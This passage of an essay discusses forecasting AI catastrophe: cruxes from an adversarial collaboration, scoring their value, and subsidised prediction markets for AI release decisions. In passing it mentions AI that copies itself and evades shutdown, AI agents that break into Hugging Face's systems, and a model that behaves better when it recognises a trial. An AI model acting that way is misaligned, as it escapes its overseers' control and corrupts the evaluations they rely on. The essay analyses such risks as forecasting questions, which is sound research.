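Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and AI risk was in the news. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, which is how their median could rise while their mean fell. The project had no comparison group of similar people who only followed the news for two months, so nobody can tell how much of this small change came from the collaboration.

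### How to score a crux

A good crux must have a reasonably likely answer that would change someone's forecast. In the example of the twelve reviewers, where ten forecast 2% and two forecast 30%, a possible crux is whether the alarming behaviour in the logs continues after engineers repair the test set-up.

Suppose one of the ten thinks there is a 5% chance that it will continue, and would then raise the estimate from 2% to 25%. That also determines what the reviewer should say if the behaviour stops, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one:

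(2% − 5% × 25%) / 95% ≈ 0.8%.

The more worried of the two reviewers thinks the behaviour is equally likely to continue or stop, and would raise their estimate to 50% if it continues and lower it to 10% if it stops. On average, finding out which happens would move that reviewer's estimate by 20 percentage points and the other reviewer's by only 2.3.

Percentage points understate changes in small probabilities, so Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic score. If *c* is the chance of a yes, *p* the present estimate, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the estimates after a yes and a no, the value of the question is

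*c* × *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*p*₀, *p*),

where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). *D* is zero if the estimate does not change and grows as the new estimate moves away from the old one. They then divided this value by the value of a perfect question, one that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. By this measure the repair test is worth 27% of the maximum to the unworried reviewer and 17% to the worried one. The unworried reviewer moves by fewer points but had much less uncertainty to remove.

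A second score measures whether learning the answer to a question would bring two people's estimates closer together. The two reviewers are now 28 points apart. They would be 25 points apart if the behaviour continues and about 9 if it stops. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question that is expected to narrow a disagreement a convergent crux, and one that is expected to widen it a divergent crux.

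### The cruxes they found

None of the AI questions due to resolve by 2030 came close to that for a typical participant. The median value of each participant's own best question was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% in the sceptical group. The table shows five of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptical) | Forecast of catastrophe if yes (concerned / sceptical) |
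|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of catastrophe | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
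| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

The question about METR was expected to narrow disagreement the most. A typical pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, started 22.7 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael, the concerned participant, would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would narrow it to about 19. Weighting these outcomes by the pair's combined estimate of their likelihood gives an expected gap about one point smaller than the initial one, a reduction of roughly 5%. Most of that reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if nobody finds the dangerous abilities.

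The question about alignment researchers increased disagreement the most. It was among the most informative for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their forecasts. Each group's best question for the period before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply follow their friends. Even so, a crux that depends on the opinion of experts whom only one side trusts will not settle much of the disagreement.

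Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The median participant in each group expected to learn nothing about catastrophe from US growth, from a law requiring tests before deployment, or from AI becoming a partisan issue. With eleven people in each group, though, much of the ranking is noise. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, only a few questions reliably stayed near the top.

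### Why the groups stayed apart

Misunderstanding is the easiest explanation to test, and it does not fit the disagreement well. After the project, each side could list the other's main arguments in terms close to the other's own. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed at least one gap. The sceptics' account of the concerned group's position omitted that group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

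A second explanation, suggested by that missing argument, is that the groups began from different base rates. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require a long chain of events. The concerned group thought survival would require such a chain, because they started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Another commenter suggested that the concerned group needs such arguments only because it is predicting a break with precedent, so its reliance on them may not reflect a general preference for theory.

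Different time horizons explain part of the gap. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (medians of 88% and 90%). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

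That near-agreement comes from both a longer period and a wider set of outcomes. For the wider set before 2100, the concerned group gave 35% and the sceptics 7.6%, a ratio of less than five, compared with more than 160 for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. Widening the outcomes therefore removed most of the difference in ratio even without extending the period. In percentage points, however, the gap grew from about 20 to 27, so whether the groups agree more about the wider set depends on which measure matters for the decision.

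A third possibility is that too little evidence will arrive soon. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since otherwise it should already be higher. No question about the next few years could be expected to move such a person far. The participants also judged one question at a time, so the data cannot show how far several surprising answers together would move them.

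The selection of participants may matter as much as any of these factors. The organisers picked people whose views were far apart and who were good at defending them, and left out everyone in between. Reviewers with weaker commitments might have changed their views more. Since all 22 people were selected this way, the data cannot show how much difference the selection made.

The project is therefore good evidence that two months of serious discussion can fail to close a gap like this, but much weaker evidence about why. Different base rates, distrust of the other side's experts and attachment to one's own camp would each leave the forecasts unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest running a similar project on another subject. If the same people split in the same way over a dispute unrelated to AI, a general difference in how they reason would be a more likely cause.

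### The forecasts since then

Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, but one forecast from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. The experts expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the experts' forecast was five years too late and the superforecasters' was ten.

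This should make readers more cautious about the superforecasters' views on the pace of AI, but it is weak evidence about catastrophe. In 2023, even a question about AI solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics had no value to the median sceptic for judging the risk. The sceptics' main objection was that they doubted capable systems would be dangerous, and showing that AI has become more capable does not address that.

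The events of 2026 bear more directly on another crux, which is whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behaviour", such as hacking on its own initiative. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%. A judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face break-in counts as disabling a system. Even a clear yes would leave the median sceptic's estimate of AI risk at only 0.2%.

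The METR question could have a similar problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong asked what "avoid being deactivated" requires. It might mean paying several cloud companies to keep copies running, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder. If the two sides don't settle such details beforehand, each can interpret the same result in its own favour.

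### What scientists say about the method

Scientists who finish adversarial collaborations seldom report that anyone switched sides. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. One remarked that people rarely change their minds but do become a little more open.

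Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. This could be motivated reasoning, though many of the projects found that each theory held under different conditions. Most of the scholars rated their adversarial collaboration above their other research, none rated it lower, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. But everyone who replied had completed a project or nearly done so, and Isch and colleagues relied on respondents' memories of their own beliefs.

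The 34% is not a benchmark for the AI project. If any change other than correcting a typing error counts, the AI forecasters did better, since 15 of the 22 changed their numbers, but most of the changes were small. The scientists also had the results of a joint experiment, while the forecasters had only each other's arguments and the news, because the events they were forecasting had not happened yet.

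### Choosing tests for one decision

A release review has an advantage over both groups. Its cruxes can concern one system over 90 days, and engineers can often settle them within days. The procedure might run as follows:

1. Each side describes the other's position until the other accepts the description.
2. Both sides list tests that could be finished before the decision.
3. Each reviewer writes down the chance of each result and the estimate they would give after it.
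4. A neutral arbiter, whom both sides trust, fixes the wording and what will count as a yes.
5. The company first runs the tests that are most likely to change the decision for their cost.

In the running example, suppose all ten unworried reviewers would respond to the repair test as the first reviewer did, and both worried reviewers as the second did. If the behaviour continues, ten people say 25% and two say 50%, so the median is 25% and the mean is about 29%, both far above the company's 5% limit. If it stops, ten say 0.8% and two say 10%, so the median is 0.8% and the mean is about 2.3%, both below it. The median and the mean led to opposite decisions before the test, but now lead to the same decision whichever result occurs, although the two sides still disagree about the risk and neither has persuaded the other. The same list of tests can also supply questions for bets.

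Participants need more than a few minutes to think through their answers in step 3. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned group twice what they would forecast if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the group's median forecast was a 37% chance of existential catastrophe, well above its original forecast. After about an hour, the median was 17%, well below that original forecast.

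## How a betting market on a safety claim works

Reviewers who have written down a probability can also bet on it. The simplest contract in a red-team market is a "yes" share, which pays $1 if a defined incident occurs within 90 days of release and nothing otherwise. A "no" share pays $1 if the 90 days pass without an incident. A reviewer who puts the chance of an incident at 30% values a "yes" share at about 30 cents, so if the price is 2 cents, she expects to make about 28 cents on each share. Her purchases push the price up, and anyone who thinks it has gone too high can buy "no" shares to push it down.

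Before trading starts, the company has to write down what counts as an incident, who will decide whether one occurred, and what happens to the bets if it withholds the model (it could refund them all).

### Reading the price as a probability

If yes shares trade at 5 cents, the price implies roughly a 5% chance of an incident. It is only a rough guide because what people will pay depends on their circumstances as well as their beliefs. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) that payments get a person to reveal their true probability only if that person is indifferent to risk and values money equally whatever happens.

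Employees of an AI company rarely meet the second condition. An engineer who owns company stock would lose money after a serious incident, so she might pay 5 cents for a yes share as insurance even if she believed the chance of an incident was 2%. A colleague who believed it was 10% might refuse to buy at any price because betting on a failure feels disloyal. The first motive raises the price and the second lowers it, and an executive cannot tell from the price which is stronger.

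Very low prices are especially unreliable. Suppose a yes share costs 2 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%. He can buy a no share for 98 cents and expect to get 99 cents back, a return of about 1% over 90 days. A savings account might pay as much, so he has little reason to correct the price. A company that needs to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk will get little help from a market like this.

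### Hanson's early proposals

Hanson wanted scientists to bet on disputed questions, because he thought universities rewarded people for being popular more than for being right. He dates his version of the idea to the autumn of 1988, but says he later found earlier publications with similar proposals (Hanson 1996, *Idea Futures*). Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, traces the idea to a challenge from around 1651. Chemical physicians, whom the established physicians kept out of the medical schools, offered to divide several hundred sick people by lot, treat half of them, and compare the number of funerals, with 300 florins at stake.

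In one scenario, Hanson imagines Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists of his time dismissed, offering a small bet at odds that imply at least a 20% chance of being proved right. His opponents must then let that figure stand or bet against it, and cannot silence him with ridicule.

In another scenario, a foundation subsidises betting on the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. A laboratory spends about $300,000 measuring it, keeps the result secret while buying bets, then publishes the result and sells the bets at a better price, making $400,000. An engineer reviewing an AI model could do the same on a smaller scale by repairing a faulty test set-up, repeating the test and trading on the result. Her trading profit would pay for a test that nobody had ordered. But she would also have a reason to keep the result secret until she had finished buying, and the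 decision on whether to release the model might come before then.

### A program that always trades

In a group of twelve, someone who wants to bet may not find anyone to take the other side. A market maker, a program or sponsor that always offers to buy and sell, solves this problem. Hanson's version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, is based on a method of paying individual forecasters.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. The logarithmic rule bases the payment on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Hanson extended this by letting anyone replace the latest forecast if they agree to make the payment due to the previous forecaster. Each person therefore makes money only if their forecast turns out better than the one they replaced, and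 loses money if it turns out worse.

Traders don't need to see any of this, because the program can present it as buying and selling shares. If it has sold *y* yes shares and *n* no shares, it calculates

*C* = *b* ln(*e*<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> + *e*<sup>*n*/*b*</sup>),

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase increases *C*. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. The current price of a yes share is

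*e*<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*y*/*b*</sup> + *e*<sup>*n*/*b*</sup>).

Suppose the company sets *b* at 100 and opens the market at 2%, the estimate of the ten unworried reviewers. To produce that price, the program starts as if it had already sold about 389 no shares and zero yes shares. The two terms in the bracket are then 1 and 49, so the price of a yes share is 1/50, or 2%.

One of the two reviewers who have read the worrying logs believes the chance is 30%. She buys about 304 yes shares, which raises the first term from 1 to 21. The price becomes 21/70, or 30%, and she pays

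100 ln 70 − 100 ln 50 ≈ $33.60.

She has paid about 11 cents a share on average, because each share cost slightly more than the one before. If the incident occurs, she collects $304 and comes out about $271 ahead. If it does not, she loses the $33.60. By her own estimate, her expected gain is

30% × 271 − 70% × 33.6 ≈ $58.

She would expect to earn less by stopping earlier or going further:

| She moves the price from 2% to | Shares bought | Cost, lost if no incident | Gain if an incident occurs | Expected gain if the true chance is 30% |
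|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 169 | $8.50 | $161 | $42 |
| 20% | 251 | $20.30 | $230 | $55 |
| 30% | 304 | $33.60 | $271 | $58 |
| 50% | 389 | $67.30 | $322 | $49 |

Each gain in the fourth column is also the difference between two logarithmic scores. For example, the gain from the move to 30% is 100 ln 0.30 − 100 ln 0.02, or about 271. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) notes that a trader in such a market in effect always faces a logarithmic scoring rule.

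### What the sponsor pays

The program buys and sells at prices that informed traders can beat, so the company should expect to lose money as a subsidy for information. According to *LOPMM* (2026), the loss equals *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of the final price to the opening price for the outcome that occurred. The number of trades in between makes no difference. If one trader moves the price from 2% to 30% and another moves it back, the company loses nothing, because the two have in effect bet against each other.

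The company's loss also has a ceiling. If the market opens at 2% and traders push the price almost to 100% before the incident occurs, the company loses 100 ln(1/0.02), or about $391. Opening at 50% limits the loss to 100 ln 2, or about $69, whichever way the question resolves. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) stresses the value of such a ceiling, which holds even if the traders know everything.

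Opening at 2% can still cost less on average. Hanson shows that a sponsor minimises its expected cost by opening at its own honest estimate. If 2% is correct, the company loses only about $10 on average (2% × $391 + 98% × $2), even if traders eventually become certain of the outcome, compared with $69 if it had opened at 50%. But if the true chance is 30%, opening at 2% costs about $119 on average. The company pays most when its opening estimate is badly wrong, which is also when it most needs the traders' information.

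Choosing *b* is harder because a larger *b* makes informed bets more profitable but raises the possible loss in proportion. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, for a given limit on the sponsor's loss, no design can absorb more trading than the others at every price. A sponsor can choose a design that makes trading easier either near 50% or near the extremes, where most safety questions would lie. Researchers are still working on how to adjust a market's capacity during trading, for example in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026).

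### How a market differs from a vote

The two worried reviewers would lose a vote on the model by ten to two, but one of them moved the market price from 2% to 30% for $33.60. She did not have to speak in a meeting, win an argument or accept the role of critic.

Her colleagues can respond. A reviewer who believes the chance is 2% would expect to make money by buying "no" shares at the new price. If each of the ten is willing to lose up to $20, together they can spend $200, which lowers the price to about 4.1%, below the company's 5% limit for release. The second worried reviewer can then push it back to 30% for about $31.50, and the ten have no money left to respond. By then the two worried reviewers have risked $65 in total, compared with the ten's $200.

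The dissenters have this advantage because they are betting on something the market considers unlikely. A share bought for a few cents pays many times its price, while someone who bets against a rare event must risk a lot to win a little. This helps people with strong evidence of a hidden danger, but it would equally help two reviewers who had misread the logs. A single 90-day period would not show whether the dissenters had found a real danger or made a mistake. Even if their 30% estimate were exactly right, they would lose the bet 70% of the time. Over many markets, people who are often wrong lose money and can move prices less, but a company may make only a handful of major releases a year.

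The ten might also decide not to respond. A colleague who sees someone pay to move the price may wonder what that person knows, much as a real dissenter makes people reconsider. But the price doesn't include the reasons a dissenter could give in a meeting. An executive who sees it jump to 30% learns that someone is worried, but not that certain logs are the cause. The jump is therefore most useful as a signal to investigate before the decision.

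As with private estimates, colleagues in a small group may guess who placed a bet. The program can hide traders' names from other traders, but whoever runs it can usually look them up.

### Few traders and small rewards

The market maker guarantees that a trade can happen, but not that enough people will trade. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) says his rule works like a market when there are many traders and like an ordinary scoring rule when there are few. With few traders, a price of 30% may be one person's unchecked estimate. The decision-maker should therefore see how many people traded and how much they risked, as well as the final price.

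The rewards also have to be large enough to make investigating worthwhile. Suppose the unworried reviewer from the earlier example runs the repair test herself and bets on the result. Her expected profit is *b* times the logarithmic value of that crux, or about $2.60 when *b* is 100, and few people would do a day's work for that. To raise her expected profit to $1,000, the company would need to set *b* at about 38,000 and accept a possible loss of about $150,000. A company that already knows which test it wants could order it for less. The market is more useful for tests and problems that management has not thought of.

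Larger prizes might not overcome the reluctance to bet against an employer. Someone who buys yes shares makes money if colleagues' work fails and customers come to harm. Even with an anonymous account, they may feel uncomfortable or fear exposure. Wording the contract neutrally and giving every reviewer the same betting budget could help, since a bet would then look like part of the job. If the company supplied the budget, reviewers wouldn't have to risk their own money, but they might bet less carefully.

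### Traders who want a particular price

If a company releases any model for which the market puts the chance of an incident below 5%, people who want a release have a reason to manipulate the price. Suppose an executive wants the release but privately agrees with the market that the risk is 30%. He can push the price from 30% to 4.9% by buying "no" shares, which pay out if there is no incident. He gains about $31 if there is no incident and loses about $181 if there is one, so by his own estimate the trade costs him about $33 on average. He might gladly pay that to keep the launch on schedule.

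The standard defence is that other traders can profit from his loss. Anyone else who believes the risk is 30% can expect to make the same $33 by moving the price back. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) shows in a theoretical model that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate on average. Uncertainty about what price the manipulator wants makes informed trading more profitable, which encourages other traders to become informed.

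Early experiments supported the more modest claim that manipulators do little damage. In an experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders a bonus that depended on the median price. Those traders tried to raise it but did not make prices less accurate, because the others adjusted the terms they would accept. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea and Porter gave some traders a stake in what outside observers believed. The traders tried to mislead the observers through the price, but Oprea and Porter found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate.

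Later results are less reassuring. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2021), Choo, Kaplan and Zultan point out that the markets in the earlier experiments did not fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators. They also describe a 2013 experiment by Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter in which manipulators made prices completely uninformative.

Choo and colleagues built a market that worked well when no trader had a stake in the managers' decision. In each of 14 sessions, eight people traded and four acted as managers. One of three possible states was true. Half the traders learned that one particular state was false, and the other half learned that a different state was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true one. The managers saw the prices at which trades took place and voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points if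 the group chose the right policy, lost 400 if it chose a wrong one, and gained 100 if it kept the status quo. In some rounds, two of the eight traders stood to receive 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

Without manipulators, the ranking of the prices was correct in more than 90% of markets. With them, it was correct in 75% of markets when everyone knew that manipulators were present, and in 68% when people knew only that there was an even chance of it. Always following the highest price would still have earned managers more than the status quo, about 200 points a round when the manipulators' presence was known and 144 when it was uncertain. But managers often ignored the price or voted against it, and on average earned less than if they had paid no attention to the market.

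When there were no manipulators but the managers knew there might be, prices remained accurate, yet the managers still gave up 37% of what the policy could have earned them. A company could therefore run an honest, accurate market and get little from it because its executives suspected that someone had rigged the price.

In one respect, a release market would be harder to protect from manipulation than the experimental one. Only two of the eight traders in the experiment had a reason to mislead, but many employees at an AI company own shares or hope for a successful launch. Traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price, but they will do so only if they know the price is wrong, have money left to bet and care more about the bet than about the release. Outside traders might have fewer conflicts of interest, but they would need access to confidential evidence.

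### Traders who can cause the outcome

The reviewer with 304 "yes" shares collects $304 if the model causes an incident. If she is also responsible for fixing a fault, she has a small financial reason to leave it unfixed. A larger market could tempt someone to trigger a failure. Holders of "no" shares are instead tempted to hide an incident or have it classified as minor.

Public betting sites have had versions of this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes bets on whether Russian forces would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The betting site settled these bets using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation. Shortly before the deadline, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured, and the site paid those who had bet on capture. The institute said the change was unapproved and dismissed a staff member. In another case, Coinbase's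 chief executive ended an investor call by reading out several words that people had bet he would say, which he later called trolling.

Astral Codex Ten warns against judging prediction markets by such stories, since the two largest sites settle thousands of markets a month. That is a fair point about how often cheating happens, but in a safety market, a single trader who causes or conceals an incident could do harm far greater than anyone's winnings. The company can limit how many shares each person may hold, though this would reduce the influence of a well-informed dissenter. Or it can bar people with direct control over the model, which would exclude many of those who understand it best.

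### A market that revealed a secret statement

In May 2023, a market on Manifold, a play-money betting site, showed how inside information can affect a market's price. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 20 May, ten days before the statement came out, someone who knew about it opened three markets on whether another well-known letter on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

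The May market opened at 50%, and traders with no inside knowledge quickly pushed it down to 10%. Then people who had seen or heard about the statement began buying. At first, bets equivalent to about $3 could make the price jump, though other traders kept pushing it back down. The center asked the market's creator to delete it. He sold his shares and removed the market from the public listings, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. These efforts drew more attention to the market.

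Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, though they thought the chance was higher, so that they could keep buying cheap shares. Some also filled the comments with jokes that made the buying look like a prank. One of the site's best forecasters was almost sure that insiders were trading, but the day before publication he still put the chance of a statement by the end of May at only 55%, and he lost money betting against it.

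Several outsiders worked out from the market that a statement was coming, but the price understated what the insiders knew because they profited from hiding it. In a release review, a worried employee who wanted to buy cheaply could likewise keep the price below the company's limit until after the decision. A larger subsidy would give that employee more reason to wait. Short trading periods, with the decision soon after they close, would leave less time to wait.

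Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said afterwards that an early leak could have left his team without a press release ready. A leak about a dangerous model could be worse. If the price of "the model will help someone break into a bank's systems" suddenly rises, everyone who can see it learns that somebody may have found a way. The company can show the price only to people with access to the evidence, but that leaves fewer traders to correct mistakes.

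### Staff who bet on their employers

By 2026, employees were using inside information on sites where people bet real money. In February, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), the analytics firm Unusual Whales had identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that bet on events at OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts had bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. The timing does not prove that the account holders worked there. Bug's *Trgovanje povlaštenim informacijama* reports that prosecutors have charged a Google engineer who allegedly used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, one of the largest sites.

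Employers have responded with new rules. Reuters' *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say* reports that Goldman Sachs prohibits certain bets on financial markets and politics, and that Bank of America restricts bets on particular companies. According to Bug, the investment firm Federated Hermes forbids staff even to hold a prediction-market account. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports that Apple has restricted betting by its employees and contractors.

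Betting on inside information is a problem on a public site partly because it is unfair to the person on the other side of the bet, and partly because the employer loses control of its secrets. But a company that sponsors its own safety market wants employees to bet on what they know, and its subsidy can cover much of what they win. The company would have to exempt its own market from any general ban on such bets and keep the ban on outside bets. Otherwise, an employee who found a fault could profit from it on a public site before telling a colleague.

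Some companies already run internal markets for other purposes. *Bridging Developer Needs and Feasible Features for AI Assistants in IDEs* (Sergeyuk, Koshchenko and colleagues, 2024) describes one at the software company JetBrains, where 102 practitioners predicted which of 12 AI features the company would build. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) describes a much larger market at Google, where more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions. A safety market would need tighter access than most internal markets, because a leaked forecast about a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers as well as competitors.

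## What a bet on safety can pay out on

Nobody can settle a bet that a model will cause an incident within 90 days of release unless the company releases the model. If the company heeds the warning and withholds the model, the predicted harm never occurs, and the person who gave the warning cannot show that she was right. A company that runs a red-team market therefore has to take care over resolution (the rule and event that settle a bet), because under some rules people earn more by understating a danger.

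### When a warning cancels the bet

In a conditional market, bets count only if someone takes a stated action. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back. The earlier market opened at 2% with *b* (which determines how much money it takes to move the price) set to 100. Suppose the company now withholds any model whose closing price is above 10% and refunds all bets.

The reviewer who has read the worrying logs still believes the chance of an incident is 30%. In the original market she expected to earn about $58 by moving the price to 30%. Under the new rule that move blocks the release, so she gets back the $33.60 she paid and earns nothing. If she stops at 9.9%, the company releases the model, her bet stands, and she expects to earn

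100 × [0.3 ln(0.099/0.02) + 0.7 ln(0.901/0.98)] ≈ $42.

She makes the most money by reporting a third of the risk she sees and letting the release go ahead. Her unworried colleagues have a similar reason to keep the price low. A reviewer who believes the chance is 2% and sees a price of 30% can expect to earn about $28 by pushing it back down to 2%, because the lower price also leads to the release, and bets are settled only if the system is released.

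A reviewer who cares more about stopping the model than about $42 can still push the price to 30%. But so can anyone else who wants to stop it, whatever they believe about its safety. Moving the price from 2% to 10.1% takes less than $9, which the company then refunds. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that trades in a market that ends up void have no financial effect on the people who made them. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back, unless the purchase comes in the last seconds of trading. A closing price above the limit could therefore reflect either a real danger or a single trader's purchase of less than $9.

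### Multiplying the payments

A decision market is a set of conditional markets used to guide a choice. Hanson proposed the idea in 1999. The flaw affects far more than safety questions. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers the markets rate as more likely to finish a project on time. The prices stand at 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, so she can profit only by correcting the price for A. If she reports honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she pretends B is incompetent and pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and she profits.

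In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make honest prediction every trader's best choice if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended this result to any decision rule that gives some action no chance of being taken. They also found that honest prediction can be made the best choice if the decision-maker keeps some chance of taking every action, whatever the prices, and divides each payment by the chance it had given the action it took.

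In the example, only release needs this treatment, because nobody is forecasting what happens if the model stays unreleased. Suppose the company releases any model priced below 10%, as before, but also releases one in twenty of those priced above it, chosen at random. When it makes such a release it multiplies all gains and losses by 20 (1 divided by 5%). The reviewer who moves the price to 30% now faces these possibilities:

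| What happens | Chance, by her own estimate | Her gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The company withholds the model and refunds her | 95% | $0 |
| It releases the model and an incident occurs | 1.5% | +$5,416 |
| It releases the model and no incident occurs | 3.5% | −$673 |

Her expected gain is again about $58, because the multiplier of 20 exactly offsets the one-in-twenty chance of release. Stopping at 9.9% would still bring her only $42, so she does best by being honest.

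The proof covers people who are indifferent to risk, have no other stake in the decision and consider one prediction at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly might still gain by misleading the others first. Few employees are indifferent between a sure $58 and a lottery that pays nothing 95% of the time. The reviewer must also be able to cover a loss of $673 on what was a $34 bet.

The company's worst-case loss rises from about $391 to $7,800. If the company cut the chance of releasing a suspect model to 1%, that loss would be $39,000, and it would grow without limit as the chance approached zero. Chen and colleagues thought the varying payments and large deposits would make these markets awkward to trade. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) develops a version in which people buy and sell shares.

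### Random releases and contained trials

Under the one-in-twenty rule, a company would sometimes release a system it believes has a 30% chance of causing serious harm. The company could argue that, if the market's 30% estimate is right, a 5% chance of release creates a risk of only 1.5%, well below the 10% it accepts elsewhere. But that figure averages the one release with nineteen cases in which nothing happens. The people at risk gain little from the better forecasts and have not agreed to take part in an experiment. For the worst harms, such as helping someone start an epidemic, no improvement in a betting market could justify the release.

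The executives would also be unlikely to go through with it. Chen and colleagues call random choice "not credible behavior" even for their hiring manager, who risks only a late project. If traders expect someone to cancel the release when a dangerous model is drawn, they will treat the real chance of release as zero, and the multiplied payments will lose their effect. Making the chance smaller does not help much either. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small chances produce highly variable payments and large worst-case losses.

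A contained trial is a better candidate. The company could run every model for 90 days with a few hundred customers and no access to outside tools, and settle bets according to whether a defined failure occurs in that period. Because the trial goes ahead whatever the market price, a warning does not cancel the bet, and the company can pay ordinary amounts.

The price would then measure the chance of a failure in the trial, which may be far lower than the chance in public use. Real attackers may never get access, some failures take longer than 90 days to appear, and a model that recognises a trial may behave better in it. If the trial would reveal only half of the incidents that a full release would cause, a reviewer who puts the risk of release at 30% should bet as though the chance were 15%. The company would then have to halve its limit, but it can only guess what fraction of incidents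 the trial would reveal. Containment can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A trial can stand in for a release when the danger would show up on a small scale and do little damage there, but not when the first failure might be the catastrophe.

### A price that depends on why the company acts

Even a conditional market with honest traders can mislead a decision-maker, because the chance of harm if the company releases the model may differ from the harm that the release would cause. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives an example from public health. A market might show higher death rates with a health programme than without it, even though the programme works, because politicians would adopt it only if many people were already dying.

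In a release review, the error can make a model look safer than it is. The more worried of the two reviewers puts the risk at 30% today but would lower it to 10% if the alarming behaviour stopped in the repair test. If everyone expects the company to release the model only in that case, a bet that counts only after a release is worth 10 cents on the dollar to her. An executive who reads that price as the risk of releasing the model now, without the repair test, will underestimate the danger by a factor of three.

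The opposite error is also possible. If traders think the company would release the model only in response to a rival's launch, the price will include the extra danger of a rushed release. A company can limit both errors by deciding as soon as trading closes, on the evidence the traders had. It can also let the decision-makers trade, so that the price reflects what they know.

### Choosing research projects by market

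In 2025 Geodesic, a new AI safety company, used conditional markets to choose research projects, where a bad choice would waste some months of work. Its *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes nine proposals for MARS, a research mentoring programme run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. ("Futarchy" means choosing actions through conditional markets.) The proposals fell into three groups, each with its own mentors, and Geodesic planned to take the one with the best forecast from each group. People traded with play money on Manifold. Geodesic believed nobody had publicly chosen research projects this way before.

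Research has no share price, so Geodesic averaged the forecasts for five events:

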